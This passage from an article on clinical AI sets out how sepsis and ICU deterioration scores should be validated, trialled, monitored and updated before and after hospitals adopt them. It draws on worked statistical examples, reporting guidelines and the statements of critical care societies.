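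Conditional adoption also needs a deadline and a comparison group, or it turns into routine monitoring. Bayesian Health's plan, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, is to track the alert's accuracy after launch, investigate any decline and assess its effect on safety and effectiveness. That could catch a software fault, but it can't replace a comparison of outcomes, since accuracy can fall because an alert is working or rise because it is doing harm. A company that can already sell its product has little to gain from a trial that might go badly, unless its authorisation or contract expires if it doesn't deliver one.

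### When an updated model needs a new trial

FDA rules on updates don't settle this question. A company uses the agency's guidance to judge whether a software change needs a new 510(k), and must review and document the change either way. It can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates. The FDA database lists no such plan for Bayesian Health's alert. Even if an update needs a new 510(k), the company again has to show equivalence, not better outcomes.

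Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to number every version, specify changes in advance and agree on what would trigger a new validation. Deciding when to repeat an outcome trial is harder. One way is to run the old and new versions on the same patients, without showing clinicians the output, and count how many patients both versions flag.

Suppose a trial found that an alert prevented 10 deaths per 1,000 patients it flagged. A new version also flags 1,000 patients, 950 of whom the old one would have flagged. If the 50 patients it drops benefited as much as the others, and the 50 it adds gain nothing, the new version prevents 9.5 deaths, so the trial's result still applies fairly well. If the two versions share only 500 patients, the new one might prevent five deaths, even if its AUROC is higher.

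The average can mislead because most of an alert's benefit may go to a few patients whom nobody suspected of being ill. If the new version no longer flags those patients, most of the benefit could be lost even if the list barely changes. The hospital should therefore check which patients dropped off the list, as well as how many. For a language model such as the one in AI Consult, clinicians would also have to compare the two versions' advice on the same cases, since an update can change what the tool recommends without changing whom it flags.

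A new trial makes sense if the update substantially changes which patients the tool flags, changes what staff are expected to do, or extends the tool to a new setting, such as from wards to intensive care. For smaller changes, a silent comparison followed by monitoring should usually be enough.

Byrne and colleagues propose an adaptive platform trial, which can test several versions of a tool at once and has no fixed end. Researchers drop a version that is unlikely to help and add a new one without setting up another study. This would suit a hospital group that updates its models every year. Byrne and colleagues want to randomise individual patients, but a platform testing a sepsis alert that calls a whole team to the bedside would usually have to randomise wards instead, and each added version would require many more wards.

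## What a score should show before it is used in intensive care

Few AI models for intensive care are tried in a working unit. Of the 1,263 studies that Berkhout and colleagues reviewed, 936 (74%) described a model in early development, 302 (24%) tested one on outside data, and 25 (2%) used one in a clinical setting. Five of those 25 hid the output from staff, five tested whether the system was workable, and 15 measured its effect. None reported a model in routine use by June 2024, when the search ended.

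Researchers most often build models to predict death, but none of the 25 studies in that last group tried to do so. Predicting death was the aim of a third of the studies that did not reach a clinical setting. Just over half of the 25 analysed images or video.

Many of the models were also trained on data from the same patients. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 562 (46%) used MIMIC, a family of public datasets from one Boston hospital. Public data let other researchers check the work, but when many models do well on MIMIC, their results are not independent. Another 37% used only the participating hospitals' own records. Berkhout and colleagues rated 53% of the development studies at high risk of bias and only 11% at low risk.

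External validation rose from 14% of studies in 2020 to 34% in 2024, but the share of studies that reached a clinical setting rose only from 1% to 3%. Companies have made few products specifically for intensive care units. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that in April 2025 the FDA's list of more than 1,000 AI devices included none dedicated to intensive care. Bayesian Health's sepsis alert, which the FDA cleared a year later, covers intensive care along with the rest of the hospital.

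### Randomised trials in intensive care

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other computerised decision support. Eight improved at least one process measure, such as how closely staff followed a protocol. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with a machine-learning early warning system. Most of the rest showed no consistent effect on patients.

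A small trial shows how fragile a report of fewer deaths can be. Over three months from December 2016, researchers randomly assigned 142 patients in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, to the hospital's rule-based sepsis alert, either alone or with a machine-learning model. The model checked each patient every hour, using mainly vital signs and age, and triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge when the risk was high. With the model, 6 of 67 patients died in hospital (9%), compared with 16 of 75 with the alert alone (21%). The average stay was 10.3 days with the model and 13.0 days without it.

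The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit. Under the usual two-sided test, one more death in the machine-learning group would have made the difference in mortality non-significant. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points.

Faster treatment can't explain a 58% drop in deaths either. Patients in the machine-learning group who received antibiotics got them 2.8 hours sooner on average. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, treating them that much sooner would prevent roughly one death in ten among those patients, and fewer than half of the group received antibiotics.

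Sepsis was also diagnosed in 24% of patients in the group with the model, compared with 12% in the group without it. This difference may be due to chance, or the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose more mild cases. If the alerts did, part of the reported fall in the death rate among patients with sepsis, from 40% to 14%, came from counting more mild cases. The trial justified running a larger trial, but not installing the alert.

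### What guidelines and societies ask for

Żerdziński and colleagues grade the evidence for a model from 0 to 3: internal testing, testing on outside or later patients, prospective evaluation, and real-world deployment. This scale puts silent running and an outcome trial on the same level, and ranks deployment above both. But a hospital can deploy a score that nobody has shown to work, so deployment is not stronger evidence. A more useful sequence has five stages, each testing something the previous stage leaves open.

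| Stage | What the score has to show | Guideline for the study | Status of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on past patients | Good ranking and calibration, elsewhere and locally, including in subgroups | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI | Established |
| Silent running | A manageable number of alerts, early enough to matter, on live data | General guidelines for observational studies | Argued for |
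| Small live study | Staff can use it without serious errors | DECIDE-AI | Argued for as a condition of use |
| Outcome trial | Patients do better, or at least no worse | SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI | Argued for as a condition of use |
| Monitoring | The score and the response still work | No single guideline | Established, though the methods vary |

Four of the named guidelines are checklists of what researchers should report. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which staff use a tool on real patients. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trial results. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives readers questions to help them judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results.

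None of the five checklists sets a minimum level of performance. A paper that reports an AUROC of 0.60 and poor calibration can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI, and a well-conducted study of a useless score can have a low risk of bias. A hospital that reads "We followed TRIPOD+AI" should therefore expect to find the results in the paper, but cannot assume they are good. Only 16% of the studies in Berkhout and colleagues' review cited any reporting standard. The risk of bias was unclear in 25% of the development studies that cited one and 43% of those that did not. The checklists may make papers easier to judge, although careful researchers are probably also more likely to use them.

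Intensive care organisations have begun to say what they expect, but their expectations differ. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) is the current sepsis guideline of the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM). It makes no recommendation for or against AI screening, and calls for studies that compare it with other methods. Prescott and colleagues also decline to recommend a group of new sepsis tests that includes Sepsis ImmunoScore, the AI product that the FDA authorised in 2024, because of the tests' cost and the lack of evidence that they help patients. They still consider it reasonable for hospitals to use these tests while studying their effect on outcomes.

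Elsewhere, the same guideline relies on accuracy, strongly recommending NEWS2 and similar scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool because qSOFA misses too many cases. Yet SCREEN, the large trial that reported fewer deaths, used qSOFA. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that qSOFA is still useful for detecting deterioration. NEWS2 might have saved more lives in the same trial, but only a direct comparison could show that.

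In its position statement on medical AI, the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (FICM, 2025) recommends that before buying a tool, a department should appraise the evidence, check that the tool has regulatory clearance for the intended use, and have enough local expertise to audit it. The department should also consider whether something other than AI would solve the problem better. The faculty is stricter about large language models, and supports their medical use in intensive care only within a cleared device or ethically approved research.

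A third statement comes from 22 experts led by Cecconi (2025). They reached agreement through discussion, without voting or formally grading the evidence. They want regulators to evaluate safety and efficacy before clinical use, and researchers to register AI trials in advance and test models in varied intensive care populations. But they warn against "rigid pre-market restrictions" and put more weight on monitoring after adoption. They call on SCCM and ESICM to write guidelines for AI, including standards for validating models.

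All three documents treat accuracy on past data as insufficient, but none sets a minimum accuracy or requires an outcome trial before use. They differ mainly on what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Prescott and colleagues withhold a recommendation but allow use alongside research, FICM leaves the decision to a well-prepared department, and Cecconi's panel relies on continued oversight. The documents are not fully independent, because Cecconi and two other members of the panel also helped write the sepsis guideline.

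### Taking one score through the stages

To illustrate the stages, suppose a hospital group wants a score that warns of deterioration in intensive care. The score predicts whether, within eight hours, a patient will have a cardiac arrest, need an unplanned breathing tube or start a drug to raise blood pressure. When it passes the alert level, a senior nurse and a doctor check the patient within 15 minutes. The first unit to test it has 20 occupied beds and one such event a day, so 5% of patient-days involve an event. The grounds for stopping in this example are arguments from the evidence in earlier sections, not rules from a guideline.

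The unit can test the score on two years of its past records, which contain 14,600 patient-days and 730 events. Suppose the score catches 70% of the events but predicts 1,095 events, 50% more than occurred. Recalibration can correct the overprediction, so it is not a reason to abandon the score. It would be more serious if the score ranked patients no better than their current blood pressure and oxygen needs, which staff can already see. In that case, FICM's advice to consider other options applies, because a simple rule may work as well and be easier to check.

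Checking a score's accuracy in subgroups takes more data than most units have. If patients on dialysis account for 73 of the 730 events, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 70% runs from about 59% to 81%. The score could be missing four in ten of their events without anyone being able to tell. Researchers would have to combine records from several units or accept that they don't know how well the score works for these patients.

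The definition of the event also needs care. If the event is receiving a breathing tube, patients who have agreed with their doctors not to have one can't have the event, however ill they become. A model trained on their records may learn to rate them as low risk, so the researchers should analyse these patients separately.

**Silent running.** Running a score on live data without showing the results to clinicians exposes a problem that tests on old records can miss: information arrives in a different order. For example, a nurse may measure a patient's urine output at 2:00 and enter it at 3:30. The finished record shows the 2:00 measurement, so a retrospective test can give it to the model 90 minutes before it would have been available.

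*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a study of 530 patients in several countries. Software generates recommended ventilator settings that clinicians do not see, and the researchers will compare them with the settings clinicians choose. Agreement is a useful safety check, but it can't show that the software would help. Recommendations that always match clinicians' choices add nothing, and when they differ, the comparison alone doesn't show which settings were better.

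The deterioration score has an advantage here because its predictions can be checked against later events. Over 100 days, the unit has 2,000 patient-days and 100 events. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, and at most one alert per patient per day, the score flags 70 of the events and gives 285 false alerts. That is between three and four alerts a day, of which about one in five is correct.

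To find out which alerts would give staff new information, the nurse in charge lists the patients who seem likely to get worse at the start of each shift, and updates the list whenever that opinion changes. Suppose 40 of the 70 correct alerts are for patients already on the list, and another ten come less than half an hour before the event. That leaves 20 alerts that could have helped.

| Alerts in 100 days of silent running | Number |
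|---|---|
| False | 285 |
| Correct, but staff already expected the patient to get worse | 40 |
| Correct and unexpected, but less than half an hour before the event | 10 |
| Correct, unexpected and early enough | 20 |
| Total | 355 |

The unit would get one potentially useful alert every five days, and staff would make about 18 checks for each useful alert. At ten minutes a check, that would take three hours of a nurse's time and three of a doctor's. Many units would accept this for a chance to prevent a cardiac arrest. If only two alerts were useful instead of 20, the score's AUROC would be the same, but each useful alert would take about 30 hours of a nurse's time and 30 of a doctor's, and the group should stop or change the alert level.

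The next step is a small live study of what staff do when they can see the alerts. For another 100 days, researchers record who responds to each alert, how soon, what they change and what goes wrong. They also ask staff why they dismiss alerts. If nurses respond to 90% of alerts in the first month and 50% in the third, the researchers should fix the alert or the response to it before involving more units.

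Who receives the alert can matter as much as the model. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department where the intervention was a sepsis warning in the patient's record and a notification to a pharmacist. With both in place, patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the next 28, compared with 22.5. The trial can't show whether the warning or the notification helped, because it tested them together, but it is still a good reason to name the person who has to act.

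Staff can also trust a score too much. Cecconi's panel gives the example of an algorithm missing an unusual case of sepsis and clinicians delaying an antibiotic because there was no alert. Researchers can test for this by checking treatment times for the 30 in 100 events that the score is expected to miss. If staff take longer to treat these patients than they took with similar patients during silent running, the lack of an alert may be reassuring them. The group should then switch the display off while it investigates.

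The panel distinguishes between two standards for people working with AI. Augmentation means clinicians do better with the tool than without it, while synergy means clinicians and the tool together do better than either alone. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a score needs evidence only of augmentation, because it is not considering replacing the clinicians.

This stage is meant to find common problems while they affect only one unit. It can't rule out rare harms. If 355 alerts lead to no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 120 alerts.

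An outcome trial protocol that follows SPIRIT-AI describes the tool precisely enough for others to know what the trial will test, including the software version and how staff use the output. Under CONSORT-AI, the report of the results should include similar detail. Munoz and colleagues found that reports of trials in intensive care often left out where the training data came from, which version ran, or how staff and software worked together. A hospital can't be sure from such a report that it would be installing what the trial tested.

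The group can also use the silent results to estimate the score's likely benefit before the trial. If patients stay four days on average, the unit admits 500 in 100 days. Suppose 75 of them, or 15%, die. If acting on the 20 useful alerts saves one patient in 20, deaths fall to 74, or 14.8%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 500,000 in each arm to detect that difference.

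No hospital group can run that trial. A group could introduce the score to its units in random order, but the 50-unit stepped-wedge trial described earlier had good power only to detect a fall of 2.7 percentage points. A trial of that size would probably detect a serious harm or an unexpectedly large benefit, but not an effect as small as this one.

Banning a bedside check for this reason would be unreasonable. The check carries little risk, and the group would know from the earlier stages how often it happens and what staff do. For a response this mild, a fair standard is to adopt the score in random order, choose in advance which outcomes to measure, including deaths, and not claim that the score saves lives until the data support this. If the alert instead prompted staff to give fluid or a stronger antibiotic, which can harm patients, the group should require an outcome trial with a favourable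 result before routine use.

### Monitoring after adoption

Monitoring starts with checks for technical faults. The example unit gets about 25 alerts a week, and chance would rarely take the number below 10 or above 40. A count outside that range suggests that something has changed, such as a laboratory reporting a result in different units or a new monitor no longer sending data. A missing input is especially dangerous because the score may stop producing alerts, which looks the same as a week in which few patients deteriorate.

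The group also has to track how staff respond and how patients fare, since a score's accuracy can fall after adoption because the score is working. FICM asks for enough local expertise to detect failures and limit the harm. Cecconi's panel also calls for hospital AI safety committees, mandatory reporting of performance, regular audits, and a way to report incidents from within the clinical software. It wants companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, as it says the EU's AI Act requires.

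Hospitals could keep a comparison group by continuing to hide a few alerts at random. If the score eventually ran in 40 units like the first, hiding one alert in ten would produce about 5,200 hidden alerts a year and 46,700 visible ones. If each alert concerned a different patient, this would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 18% in the share of patients who deteriorate after an alert. Repeated alerts about the same patient would make the comparison less precise. Staff might object to hiding a warning they could have used, and they would be right if a trial had already shown a clear benefit. While nobody knows whether the alerts help, patients whose alerts are hidden still receive the care that everyone received before the score was introduced.

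The group should decide in advance which updates require a return to silent running and who can switch the score off. Otherwise, a unit that notices a problem at the weekend may have to wait for a committee before acting.

### When a score informs limits on treatment

A score should meet a much higher standard if doctors use it to help decide whether to withhold or withdraw life support. A wrong prediction that a patient will die can then lead to the patient's death, which makes the prediction look correct. Suppose the same company offers a second score, which estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital, for use in discussions with families.

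| | Score that prompts a bedside check | Score that informs limits on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | Ten minutes each for a nurse and a doctor | Possibly the patient's life |
| Past patients | Accuracy at the alert level | Survival among high-risk patients who kept full treatment |
| Silent running | Long enough to count useful alerts | Until long-term recovery is known |
| Live study | Whether staff respond, and whether silence reassures them | Whether doctors decide sooner or stop looking for other evidence |
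| Outcome trial | Can run during adoption | Before routine use |
| Main reason to stop | Few alerts tell staff anything new | Patients with a "hopeless" score recover |

Ordinary calibration is not enough for the second score. Suppose it gave 200 past patients a 95% risk of death, and 190 of them died, exactly as predicted. Suppose also that doctors had withdrawn life support from 120 of the 200, all of whom died. Ten of the 80 patients who kept full treatment then survived, which is 12.5% rather than the 5% implied by the score.

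A family asking about the chance of survival with continued treatment needs a figure that the score doesn't provide. If none of the 120 could have survived, the answer for the whole group is 5%. If they had the same chance as the other 80, it is 12.5%, and some families would make a different decision at that figure. The true figure is probably between the two, because doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst. The 12.5% is also uncertain because it comes from only 80 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 22%.

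Running the score without showing it to doctors helps only if they also delay decisions based on older tests that might be wrong in the same way. Researchers would still have to follow survivors for months, since a patient who is unconscious when leaving intensive care may later recover. A sound protocol would set a minimum time before anyone may use the score and require a second, independent assessment. The trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, discussed earlier, has a similar rule for its patients.

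An outcome trial would also need a measure of success other than the number of deaths. If the score correctly identifies patients who will die whatever doctors do, using it may leave the number of deaths unchanged while sparing those patients days on a ventilator. If the score is wrong, more patients will die. The trial therefore has to show that as many patients make a good recovery as before, and that the rest receive less unwanted treatment. If 20% of patients make a good recovery under current care, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each arm to rule out a fall of one percentage point, even if it randomised patients individually.

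Death is a convenient outcome to predict because researchers can easily obtain records of who died, but they have much more trouble finding a safe use for the prediction. This may be why so many mortality models have not been put into practice. A hospital could use such a model to compare units or plan staffing, since neither requires a decision about an individual patient. Using it to limit one patient's treatment requires evidence that validation on past records can't supply.

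The best argument for allowing these scores sooner is that doctors already make such predictions without formal validation. A doctor's estimate can be too pessimistic, and families may never learn how uncertain it is. A well-tested score might correct some of these errors, particularly if it shows that a patient has a better chance than the team assumed. Researchers could start by letting the score prompt a second opinion before doctors withdraw treatment, but not letting it be a reason to withdraw it. The main risk would then be longer treatment for some patients who will die anyway, which is a harm but leaves time to correct a mistake.

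Teams would still need to fit the score into how they make these decisions with patients and families. Professional guidance on such decisions includes SCCM's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (2025). A predicted risk, however accurate, contains no information about what a patient would consider an acceptable recovery, and two patients with the same 10% chance of survival may reasonably want opposite things.
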